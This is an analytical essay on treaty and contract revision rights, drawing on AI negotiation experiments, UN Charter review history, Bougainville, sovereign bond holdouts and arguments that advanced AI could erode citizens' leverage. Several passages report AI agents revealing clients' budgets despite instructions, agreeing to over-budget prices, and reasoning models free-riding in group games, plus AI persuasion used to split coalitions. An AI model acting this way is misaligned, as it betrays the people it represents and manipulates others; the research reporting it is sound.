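In real disputes, experience, money and good advice usually go together. Experiments with AI agents can separate them, because a researcher can change the negotiator and leave the client and the goods the same.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran in December 2025 for 69 staff volunteers, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy, and AI agents then did all the negotiating without consulting them. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

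The company ran three more versions of the same market for comparison. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good |
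|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

The mean price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

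The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. With so few people, the 17 to 11 split could reflect chance or a weak awareness of the difference.

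The participants were colleagues trading household goods for small sums, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic also warns that its price comparison covers only completed sales, so it may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

*The Automated but Risky Game*, an earlier paper by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), simulated negotiations using listings for real cars, electronics and houses. Nine models played buyer and seller over 50 products, with five different budgets for the buyer. To measure the financial effect of the gap between models, the researchers matched a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, against three weaker ones in 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 had obtained against itself, while weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more. The average price was about $1.4 million, so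 houses must dominate those percentages. Another AI model estimated the sellers' costs, and the researchers did little to improve the models' instructions.

Many buyers' agents revealed their clients' budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyer accepted. Weaker models also agreed to prices over budget more often. One small model did so in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

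Two studies support the finding that the choice of model matters. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 13 models bargained with six types of simulated opponent, and behaviour varied two to eight times as much between models as it did when one model faced different opponents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts in which each side had private information. The more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably refused contracts that would have left their own side worse off than no deal.

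A model that haggles well can still misjudge its client's position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave models strong or weak alternatives and more or less time pressure. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models generally conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions as a buyer when it had the advantage. Conceding more from a strong position is a serious fault for a beneficiary, because the point of a revision right is to use leverage while it lasts. Models newer than those tested in 2025 may do better.

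All these experiments involve quick bargains, mostly over a single price. Treaty talks last for months and cover many linked issues, and officials decide what to accept. The experiments show that unequal agents produce unequal deals when people hand over the whole negotiation to them. They reveal less about officials who use AI for research but make the decisions themselves.

### Could cheap AI advice help the poorer side?

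The optimistic argument is that AI advice should help poor governments more than rich ones, because a poor government may otherwise have no adviser. A ministry with three lawyers could use a cheap model to read thousands of pages of geological data, find precedents and test a draft for loopholes, work that a rich government already has people to do.

Research on ordinary work supports this. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14% on average and by about a third among the least experienced and least skilled, but had little effect on the best. However, these workers all had the same tool and were not competing with one another. In a negotiation, the richer side can buy a better model or run many more copies for longer. Zhu and colleagues tested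 six sizes of one model family and found that the larger models got better deals as both buyer and seller.

Cheap advice also provides only some of the advantages on Galanter's list, such as expertise and a lower cost of preparing a case. It cannot easily provide a reputation for carrying out threats, personal contacts among officials or the ability to absorb a loss. Advice from a model trained mainly on public text will also contain little information about the other side's private limits.

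Advice cannot create bargaining power either, and a beneficiary that has lost it gains little even from perfect negotiating. Cheap AI advice should therefore help most when the two sides still need each other and one of them lacks staff. Timor-Leste in 2003 fits that description better than an ally trying to renegotiate after an intelligence explosion.

### Disclosure duties

A duty to disclose, such as the one in American labour law, is the most direct way to tell beneficiaries that conditions have changed. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that Truitt Manufacturing could be found to have bargained in bad faith because it said it could not afford a pay rise and then refused to show the union any evidence. Employers learned to say that they would not pay more, rather than that they could not, and the National Labor Relations Board largely accepted the distinction in 1991. A disclosure duty is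 easy to avoid when it depends on what the stronger party chooses to argue, and harder to avoid when a clause lists which records must be handed over and when.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay from Free Systems, proposes that AI companies supply data on how people use their systems and which jobs those systems displace. It argues that the people affected, rather than the companies, should negotiate the post-AGI social contract, and that they will need clear information to do so. It also proposes profit-sharing commitments that would take effect automatically if unemployment reached a set level. Officials already measure unemployment, so this trigger would be easier to certify than the arrival of AGI, though they would still have to show that AI was the cause.

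Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some usage data, but they do so voluntarily and choose what to measure. Free Systems doubts that company data will be enough without better government statistics. To support a revision right, the agreement would have to require the stronger party to report data, and an outside auditor would need access to check the figures.

### Independent valuation

The Timor Sea commissioners tried independent valuation, but the result was disappointing. Timor-Leste wanted a pipeline to its own south coast, where a new gas plant would create jobs, while the companies holding the licence preferred an existing plant in Darwin. When the governments could not choose by their December 2017 deadline, the commissioners hired an expert in oil and gas planning and asked Timor-Leste and the companies what would make the other's plan workable. In February 2018 they gave both governments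 a comparison of the two plans, but there was still no agreement when the commissioners reported in May.

The governments disagreed about more than the value of the gas. Timor-Leste wanted an industry as well as revenue, and although an expert can value an asset, no expert could tell it how much money to give up for an industry. Valuation should work better where the parties have already agreed on a formula and need only a figure to put into it. They also need to choose the valuer, or the method for choosing one, when they sign.

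### Funded advisers

Subsidised advice has a better record. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which opened in Geneva in 2001, gives poorer countries cheap legal help in trade disputes. In 2004 it helped Bangladesh challenge India's duties on car batteries, the first World Trade Organization complaint by a least developed country. India removed the duties the following year, before any panel had ruled. But hardly any other least developed country has since brought a complaint, so they evidently lacked more than affordable lawyers.

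In 2005, Liberia's unelected transitional government signed an iron-ore contract with the steel company Mittal. The elected government that took over in 2006 renegotiated it with help from foreign lawyers and financial analysts, some of whom worked for free. Under the new terms, the state regained control of the railway and port, and the company lost its generous tax holiday. The campaign group Global Witness published a damaging report on the original contract during the talks, so the new terms cannot be attributed to the advice alone.

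Timor-Leste could hire leading international lawyers, but it also needed to talk to them in private. In December 2013 Australian agents seized documents from one of its legal advisers in Canberra. Timor-Leste went to the International Court of Justice, which ordered Australia in March 2014 to keep the material sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia later returned the documents. A clause that funds advisers should therefore also protect their files. It should also place the money in a fund that the stronger party cannot freeze.

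### Equal access to advanced models

No government appears to have tried writing equal access to AI models into a treaty's revision clause. The nearest thing to a trial is the comparison of markets in Anthropic's experiment, where the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The goods in the two groups were not identical, so the difference in models may not have caused the whole gap.

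The stronger party might accept such a clause because it can also benefit from a capable counterpart. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats capability as a source of joint gains, and a better-advised beneficiary is less likely to reject a good offer through misunderstanding. But if the stronger party expects to gain more from the beneficiary's ignorance than from a better joint deal, it has good reason to refuse.

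In an agreement about AI, the beneficiaries' adviser could be a model supplied by the other party. That party could read their questions, weaken the model before the talks or keep a better version for itself. A clause could entitle the beneficiaries to the same model version and computing time as the other party's negotiators, on machines that the beneficiaries control, starting a year or more before the review. An auditor would have to confirm that the versions match, because the beneficiaries might not realise they had the weaker model, just as Anthropic's employees mostly did not.

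## Coordination among many beneficiaries

Beneficiaries who know when to revise an agreement and what to ask for can still get nothing if there are too many of them to act together. If one state holds a revision right, its government can decide to use it, but a hundred states, or all the people living near a mine, have to agree on a demand and share the work and expense of pressing it. This can fail even if every one of them wants the change.

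### Free-riding, uncertainty and holdouts

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained one reason that many beneficiaries can fail to coordinate. Suppose a revised treaty would bring each of 100 states a gain of $1 million, and the diplomatic campaign to get it would cost $3 million. The states would gain $100 million together, but no state would pay $3 million alone to gain $1 million. Each would also receive its gain whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Olson noted that a group with one large member may escape the problem. A state that stood to gain $10 million would run the campaign alone, and the other 99 would benefit without contributing.

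People free-ride less than this simple account predicts. In laboratory games where players can put money into a common pot that benefits everyone, they typically contribute about half of what would be best for the group, and less as the game goes on. Outside the laboratory, many American public-sector unions could charge fees to nonmembers they represented until 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that they needed each worker's consent. Within a year the number of fee-payers at AFSCME, one of the largest unions, fell from about 112,000 to about 2,200, while most of its full members kept paying their dues. Olson's argument fits the fee-payers much better than the members.

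Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) describes a different failure, in which a ruler can abuse the rights of either of two groups and stay in power as long as one of them remains loyal. The groups could stop the abuse by resisting together, but a group that resists alone fails and ends up worse off. They may also disagree about what counts as an abuse, and the ruler can share the proceeds with one group to keep its support. Weingast thought that a constitution helps citizens mainly by setting public limits, so that everyone can see when a ruler has broken them and expect others to react.

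Resistance is harder to coordinate when more groups must take part. Suppose a group gains 3 if everyone resists and loses 1 if it resists and another group does not. With two groups, each should resist if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will. With ten groups, all of them needed, each should resist only if it is at least 86% confident that each of the other nine will, assuming their decisions are independent.

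Free-riders stay out because they expect the others to succeed without them, whereas Weingast's groups stay out because they expect the others to fail. Free-riders therefore need a reason to contribute, such as a fee or a benefit reserved for members, while Weingast's groups need some assurance that the rest will act.

Holdouts are a problem when a change needs everyone's consent. If each of 20 members is 95% likely to agree to a sensible proposal, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 agree is only 36%. A member that knows its signature is indispensable may also refuse in order to get something extra.

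### The review conference that the UN never held

The UN Charter gives the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto. Many smaller states objected to this at the founding conference in 1945, and Article 109, which provides for a conference to review the Charter, was partly a concession to them. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) explains that calling the conference takes a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and the votes of any nine members of the Security Council, and that each state would have one vote at the conference. The permanent members cannot veto the conference, but any of them can block its results, because changes to the Charter take effect only when two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent ones, have ratified them.

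Formally, UN members other than the five permanent members of the Security Council could call a conference to review the Charter at any time. This requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 of 193 members, and of nine Security Council members. The states of Africa, Asia and Latin America number more than 129, and nine of the ten elected Council members could provide the Council votes.

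The Charter made it even easier to call a conference in 1955. If none had met by then, the question would go on the Assembly's agenda automatically, and approval would need only a simple majority there and seven votes in the Council, which then had eleven members. The United Nations had prepared for the decision since 1953 by compiling a study of how its main bodies had applied each article.

The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* predicted outright opposition to a conference only from the Soviet bloc, but noted reservations among Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and neutral countries. In September British diplomats informally gave the Americans a draft resolution, which the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* reproduces. The draft said that a conference would be desirable "at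 an appropriate time" and left the date to a committee of the five permanent members and six others.

The Assembly accepted the phrase in November, although it put every member on the committee. The Council agreed to the plan in *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* by nine votes to one, with one abstention. The Soviet Union voted against it but could not block the decision. The members had used their right exactly as written and decided to wait.

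The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) lists resolutions that extended the committee's life in 1957, 1959, 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965. In September 1967 the committee met for two days and recommended that it continue, this time without setting a date for its next report. Nobody voted against the recommendation, and seven members abstained. The Soviet delegate said that states should comply with the Charter and had no reason to review it. When Canada's delegate asked whether a single government could call the committee together, the chairman replied that any government could ask the Secretary-General, who would then consult the others.

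Colombia raised the matter again in 1969, and in 1975 the Assembly created a Special Committee on the Charter and then considered the committee's report every year. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on the Charter of the United Nations*, delegates in 2009 blamed the committee's declining output on a lack of political will, and several suggested shorter meetings.

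The veto over the results partly explains the lack of political will, since few governments will spend years preparing proposals that any one of five states can block. The beneficiaries also disagree with each other. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats on the Security Council. Italy, Pakistan and others oppose new permanent seats, and African governments want two of them, with vetoes. A conference open to every proposal would raise all these disputes at once. American voters who want one reform are wary of calling a state convention for the same reason.

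Members have managed to act together on a narrower demand. In 1963 the newly independent countries wanted more seats on the Security Council, and the Assembly voted to enlarge it from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members still ratified the change, and the United Nations records that it took effect on 31 August 1965. The change went through the ordinary amendment procedure, which gives the permanent members the same veto as Article 109. They gave up little, because enlargement left their vetoes intact, but they did give way to a large majority that had agreed on one demand.

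This gives some support to Ryan's view that a conference could matter even if amendment is unlikely, because the permanent members would have to respond publicly to a list of demands. Those demands would first have to be agreed. Interest has grown in 2026. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* reports that Romania called for invoking Article 109 in the Assembly and that India raised the mandate for a review in the Security Council. In June a forum of former heads of state and government asked for a conference that would "rebalance power", according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). In November Ryan was still urging governments to begin the diplomatic groundwork.

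The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a weaker version of the same right. Article 19 of its Covenant let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable. Bolivia tried to use Article 19 in 1920 and China in 1929, but the Assembly never gave such advice.

### The Bougainville reviews

The reviews of the Bougainville Copper Agreement had dates fixed in advance, and nobody could veto them. Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, had one of the world's largest copper mines from 1972. The Australian colonial administration had signed the agreement in 1967 with Bougainville Copper, a subsidiary of the mining group Conzinc Riotinto of Australia. In 1974, shortly before independence, Papua New Guinea's new government renegotiated it and won much higher taxes despite strong resistance from the company.

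The 1974 text added a review clause that required the government and the company to meet in the seventh year, and every seven years after that, to consider in good faith whether the agreement was still operating fairly to each of them. If it was not, they had to use their best endeavours to agree on changes. The first review, due in 1981, collapsed, and the second, due in 1988, never started.

The company took the initiative in 1980 with a list of 16 topics. It mainly wanted permission to look for more ore, because the quality of the ore it was mining was falling. The government took a year to reply with its own list. The two had few serious differences, since both wanted the mine to grow. The review stopped because the national government and the provincial government of Bougainville quarrelled over who got the money. *Bougainville*, a study by Regan, a lawyer who advised the island's leaders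 in later peace talks, gives the division of the mine's cash revenue from 1972 to 1989.

| Recipient | Million kina | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National government | 1,078 | 61.5% |
| Private investors | 577 | 32.9% |
| Provincial government | 75 | 4.3% |
| Local landowners | 24 | 1.4% |

The province demanded a royalty of 5% instead of 1.25%, direct control of part of the tax revenue and a large shareholding. It was not a party to the agreement, and the national government refused to let it join the review in its own right. It had some leverage because the national government did not want to lift a ban on mineral exploration without its support. Ministers offered shares and development money but no increase in royalties. In the autumn of 1981 local groups blocked the mine for four days, and within three weeks the government improved its offer, though not nearly enough for the province. The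 company then withdrew. The cabinet suspended the talks in May 1982 and lost power after an election the next month.

The company said in late 1987 that it was ready for the second review. Quodling, Lepani and colleagues (1992), in *Perspectives on the Crisis*, record that nobody took up its proposal to discuss how the national and provincial governments should share the money. Paul Quodling, who gave this account, had managed the company and had an interest in showing that others were at fault. But the national government does seem to have been slow, since it put together a negotiating team only about a year later, after violence had begun.

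The people whose land the mine had taken had no seat in either review. Regan counts 829 blocks of land under the company's three main leases, with about 440 registered owners from six language groups. The owners could organise when they had a clear target. In 1979 they founded a landowners' association, and the next year they blocked roads and won a better compensation agreement.

The association itself then became a source of conflict. The registered owners were supposed to pass on compensation to their relatives, and some kept it. A few older men controlled both the association and a trust fund that was meant to benefit everyone. In August 1987 younger landowners led by Perpetua Serero and Francis Ona set up a rival leadership. Late in 1988 the campaign turned to sabotage, including the destruction of pylons that carried the mine's electricity. The mine closed in 1989, and Ona became the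 leader of an armed rebellion. The war lasted until 1997. Some estimates put the death toll as high as 20,000, on an island that had about 150,000 people when the war began. A peace agreement followed in 2001, but the mine was still closed in 2016.

Disagreement on the Papua New Guinean side was therefore the main cause of the first failure and contributed to the second. Completed reviews might not have prevented the war, though several participants later suggested they would have. A successful review in 1981 would most likely have led to more mining, which would have made the landowners' main complaints worse. Regan also traces the conflict to several groups with different grievances, only some of them about the mine.

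The clause's more basic fault was that it gave the right to a government whose interests were closer to the company's than to those of the people living beside the pit. Talks between only the national government and the company were never likely to produce a common demand. Yet the company could not dig without the landowners' acquiescence, so they had plenty of bargaining power but no legal way to use it.

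### What happened when bondholders could outvote holdouts

Government bonds offer better evidence than treaties on how to fix a coordination failure, because lawyers changed the rule and the results are quantitative. When a country cannot pay its debts in full, its bondholders may all do better by accepting a cut than by facing years of default. But each bondholder would do better still by being paid in full while the others accepted the cut.

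Until the early 2000s, most government bonds issued under New York law required every holder's consent to any change in the payment terms. Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of bonds in 2001. In 2005 it offered replacements worth roughly 30 cents on the dollar, and holders of 76% of the debt accepted. A second offer in 2010 raised the share to about 93%. Investment funds that held some of the remaining bonds, which they had often bought cheaply, sued in New York for full payment. In 2012 a judge barred Argentina from paying the holders who had accepted unless it also paid the holdouts. After the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Argentina defaulted again in 2014. It settled in 2016 for about $9.3 billion, half of which went to four groups of funds.

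A collective action clause removes the power to hold out by letting a qualified majority of bondholders bind the minority. Such clauses had long been common under English law, and Mexico made them standard in New York with a bond it issued in 2003. They let holders of 75% of a bond series change its payment terms. But each series voted separately, so an investor who bought just over a quarter of one small series could block the change there.

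Greece used both pooled and series-by-series voting in its 2012 debt restructuring. Most of its bonds were under Greek law, so its parliament could retroactively add a clause allowing a single vote across all of them. Holders of the foreign-law bonds voted series by series, and the proposed change failed in about half of the 36 series. Greece paid the holdouts, who held €6.4 billion of bonds, in full. In 2014 the bond industry's trade association published a model clause that lets countries pool votes across series, and Argentina used pooled voting in 2020.

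| Restructuring | Consent needed to bind everyone | Accepted the offer | Share of debt exchanged in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2005 and 2010 | Every holder | 76%, then about 93% | About 93% |
| Greece 2012, Greek-law bonds | Two-thirds of votes across all series, with half the debt voting | 86% | 100% |
| Greece 2012, foreign-law bonds | Usually 75%, series by series | Varied by series | Roughly three-quarters |
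| Argentina, 2020 | For most newer bonds, two-thirds across the pool and half of each series | 93.5% | 99% |

Nearly the same share of Argentina's creditors voluntarily accepted its restructuring offers in 2010 and 2020, leaving 6% or 7% who did not. The holdouts in the first case tied up the country's finances for more than a decade. In 2020, a clause in the bonds let the majority bind nearly all of the holdouts within four months of default. The 2020 offer was also much more generous, at about 55 cents on the dollar, so the comparison is imperfect.

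Chuck Fang, Julian Schumacher and Christoph Trebesch examined 23 sovereign bond restructurings since 1994 and found more holdouts where losses were larger and where a bond series was small. Collective action clauses reduced holdouts, but voting series by series was not enough to ensure high participation. In their simulations, only a single vote across all series came close to eliminating holdouts.

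One danger of majority rule is that the stronger party may choose who counts as the majority. Argentina reserved the right to decide after the vote which bond series to count together. Creditors objected and got tighter wording in the new bonds.

MacAskill's draft treaty has the same weakness in another form. Its two-thirds threshold counts the American votes too, so it does not commit the eight smaller founders to a common position. They would need a pact among themselves under which, say, two-thirds of their own votes could set a demand that all eight must support. States will accept this less readily than bondholders did. Bondholders all want money and can sell if they dislike the result, whereas the eight founders may want different things and cannot easily sell their place in a treaty.

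### Rights that come with an organisation

Beneficiaries coordinate more easily through an existing organisation. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested a version of this idea on national constitutions in a 2016 article and in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They distinguished rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form unions, political parties and religious groups, from rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech or freedom from torture. A union already has members, money and staff, and will fight to protect its own existence, whereas a person whom the police have silenced must first find allies.

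They compared what constitutions promised with how governments behaved, using data on most of the world's countries over several decades. They found that countries whose constitutions contained the organisational rights tended to respect those rights more in practice, but they found no such link for the individual rights. They also used survey experiments and case studies in Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia.

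The statistics cannot fully establish cause and effect. A country with strong unions may write union rights into its constitution because the unions are strong, and the scores for government behaviour depend on how researchers interpret human rights reports. The case studies help because they show organisations using constitutional rights in court and on the streets, though this resistance more often slows a determined government than stops it.

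This suggests giving the beneficiaries of a revision right a standing body with its own budget, instead of leaving them to assemble one when the review date comes. Somebody must still pay for it, so the free-rider problem returns. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes a levy scheme that would enrol all workers automatically and let them spend the money on union membership, legal help or training. Nobody has tried it. Organisations can also divide the people they are supposed to unite, as the landowners' association and its trust fund did in Bougainville.

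### Dates that everybody can see

A scheduled review might also help by setting a time for everybody to act. The political scientist Michael Manulak makes this argument in *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022). Before a government can negotiate seriously, it has to study the options, settle disputes between ministries and get a mandate from its cabinet. This takes a lot of effort, which is wasted if other governments have not done the same. Conditions usually change gradually, so there is no obvious moment to begin, and an institution that works badly today will still be there next year. Each government therefore waits for the others.

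A conspicuous date can end the waiting because each government expects the rest to prepare for it. Manulak's main example is the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Most of the problems on its agenda had been building up for a decade or more, and no sudden crisis explains the timing. Governments chose the year because it was 20 years after the first UN environment conference, in Stockholm. The Rio process produced three treaties, including the one on climate change. More than a third of global UN environmental treaties date from two periods of about two years each, in the early 1970s and early 1990s.

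Anniversaries may not fully explain the clustering. The Cold War ended just before Rio, which made many kinds of agreement easier, and public concern about the environment was high in both periods. Anniversaries that produced little are also easy to forget. The UN's fiftieth and sixtieth anniversaries, in 1995 and 2005, prompted large reform efforts, but neither led to a change in the Security Council's membership.

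Article 109 is a harder case for the theory, because 1955 met all of Manulak's conditions for a focal point. Governments had known the date for ten years and had two years of preparatory studies, and the voting threshold was lower than it would be in any later year. Yet they converged on postponement. The Bougainville reviews also had fixed dates, but the company prepared for both in good time and the government did not.

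With a set date, beneficiaries know when to prepare but not what to demand, and the date has little force if it can pass without consequences. The nuclear powers probably made concessions in 1995 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty required a decision then, whereas in 1955 the Assembly could satisfy the Charter by promising to choose a date later.

### Could AI help groups agree, or divide them?

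Nobody has tested AI with the holders of a real revision right, but some experiments address parts of the problem. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

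A tool like this could help beneficiaries draft a common demand, which UN members have failed to do for decades. However, the participants only had to endorse a statement. They did not have to pay for a campaign or risk retaliation, and no opponent was trying to split them, so the experiment did not test whether the tool can overcome free-riding or the fear of acting alone.

An opponent might also divide a group by persuading its members separately. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either another person or the model. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that did not end in a tie. People given the same facts about their opponents were no more persuasive as a result. A stronger party could use such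 a model to send each beneficiary a different argument for settling separately, much as Weingast's ruler buys off one group at a time. A government that can spot protests before they start may not need to persuade anyone. But the debates lasted minutes and concerned general topics, and officials defending an assigned position may be harder to persuade.

Beneficiaries might also let AI agents bargain within the group for them, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of language models play a common-pot game in which they could punish those who gave too little. Some conventional models kept contributions high, while several models trained to reason step by step gave little and benefited from what others contributed. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test an agent for free-riding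 before relying on it to maintain a coalition.

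## How advanced AI could empty the right

A coalition that holds together still needs something it can withhold from the stronger party, and advanced AI could take that away. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Need: citizens, workers and smaller states get agreements honoured and revised partly because others need their labour, taxes, soldiers or supplies.
2. Replacement: advanced AI could remove that need.
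3. Commitment: whoever gains from the change cannot credibly promise beforehand to renegotiate fairly afterwards.
4. Timing: the change may be complete before the review date, or happen without the beneficiaries noticing.

If all four are true, a revision right that was valuable at signing may exist in name only by the time anyone tries to use it.

The argument applies both to people within a society and to states dealing with one another, but their leverage comes from different sources.

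| | Within a society | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Citizens and workers | Smaller members of an AI agreement |
| Stronger party | The government, or the companies that own the AI | The state that controls the AI project |
| What it needs from them | Work, taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance | Chips, chip-making machines, sites, electricity and military cooperation |
| What could end the need | AI that does the work, earns the taxable profits and polices the population | Its own chip industry, a large enough stock of chips, or a decisive strategic advantage |
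| Other protection | Elections, courts and constitutions | Treaties, alliances and reputation |

TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025) briefly states the argument as it applies within a society. It describes work as most people's main bargaining chip and uses the term "the intelligence curse" for the risk that governments and companies with AGI will lose their reasons to invest in people.

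### Where leverage has come from

During the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled most western governments gave poorer men the vote, although poorer voters were likely to tax the rich more heavily. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so to prevent revolution. In the paper's model, the poor can threaten a revolt only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. If dangerous years are rare, the offer is worth too little to prevent a revolt. The vote is worth more because poor voters will still set the tax rate in quiet years.

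The model also implies that the poor may get money without the vote if they can threaten a revolt almost every year, since they can then expect the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while its old elite kept control, whereas Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote. On this account, people whose leverage is temporary need a share of control before their leverage disappears, because they can't rely on promises as people with lasting leverage can.

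The British record fits the theory well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform of 1867 followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park. It increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of that increase.

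Changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class could also explain the reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat rulers faced at home, and found strong support for it. For example, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out. But a revolution next door can inspire reformers as well as frighten rulers, and this method cannot fully separate the two effects.

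A revolt is dangerous to a government partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders to put it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes several other ways that states depend on people. States need workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund them and recruits to defend them, which has given rulers reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced to.

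Governments funded by oil need their people less. In a review of research on oil and democracy, Ross (2015) reports that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully moved to democracy. Authoritarian states with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies before 1980, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely. The difference appeared after most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, giving their governments control of the money.

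The usual explanation is that a government with oil income can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, and people who pay little tax demand less in return. An experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers supports part of this. A treatment representing taxation led villagers to monitor officials more closely, while one representing a windfall did not.

Some economists and political scientists dispute the link between oil and autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data going back to 1800, found that changes in a country's oil wealth did not change its level of democracy. Ross replies that autocrats probably need years of high revenue to secure their position, and that the data mostly covers years before governments controlled the oil money. He is defending his own earlier work, but a statistical review of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

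Oil states also show that people can be comfortable without having influence. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman receive subsidised services and many have government jobs, so *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is wrong to list these countries with Venezuela among states where most citizens live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Saudis and Omanis still cannot vote their rulers out. The beneficiaries of an AI agreement could similarly receive generous payments and have no way to change its terms.

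### Can rights last without need?

The simplest objection is that votes and courts do not depend on anyone's economic usefulness. *How to Count AIs* (2026), in a discussion of gradual disempowerment, raises the point that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Norway, the standard example, was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. The research Ross reviews is divided on how oil affects existing democracies. Some studies find it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a smaller group finds it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms poorer ones. Norway's government saves most of its oil money in a national fund and pays for most of its budget from other revenue, so it still needs a working population. Its experience shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but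 surviving when the government needs nobody's work would be harder.

Retired and severely disabled people are a harder case for the need premise. In many countries they have votes, pensions and legal protection even though they supply little labour and no soldiers. Norms and elections evidently help protect them. However, the government still depends on workers, who expect to grow old themselves and have parents to support. No society has yet tested whether the same protections would last if almost nobody's work was needed.

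Governments have also taken the vote away after granting it. French men won universal suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 new restrictions removed 2.8 million of them from the electorate. Louisiana did much the same to its Black voters half a century later, as described earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the elite cannot take back the vote, because people who have formed political parties are hard to exclude. If AI made exclusion easy, that assumption would be less likely to hold.

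A government might also leave the vote in place and change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, an elite without rivals moves society faster towards an even split, from which it can easily assemble whatever majority it needs next. Competition can reverse this, because opponents can also win over a divided society, and a leader who expects to lose power may prefer to unite people around a position that rivals cannot easily shift them from. This is a theoretical result, but it suggests that elections protect people better where power regularly changes hands.

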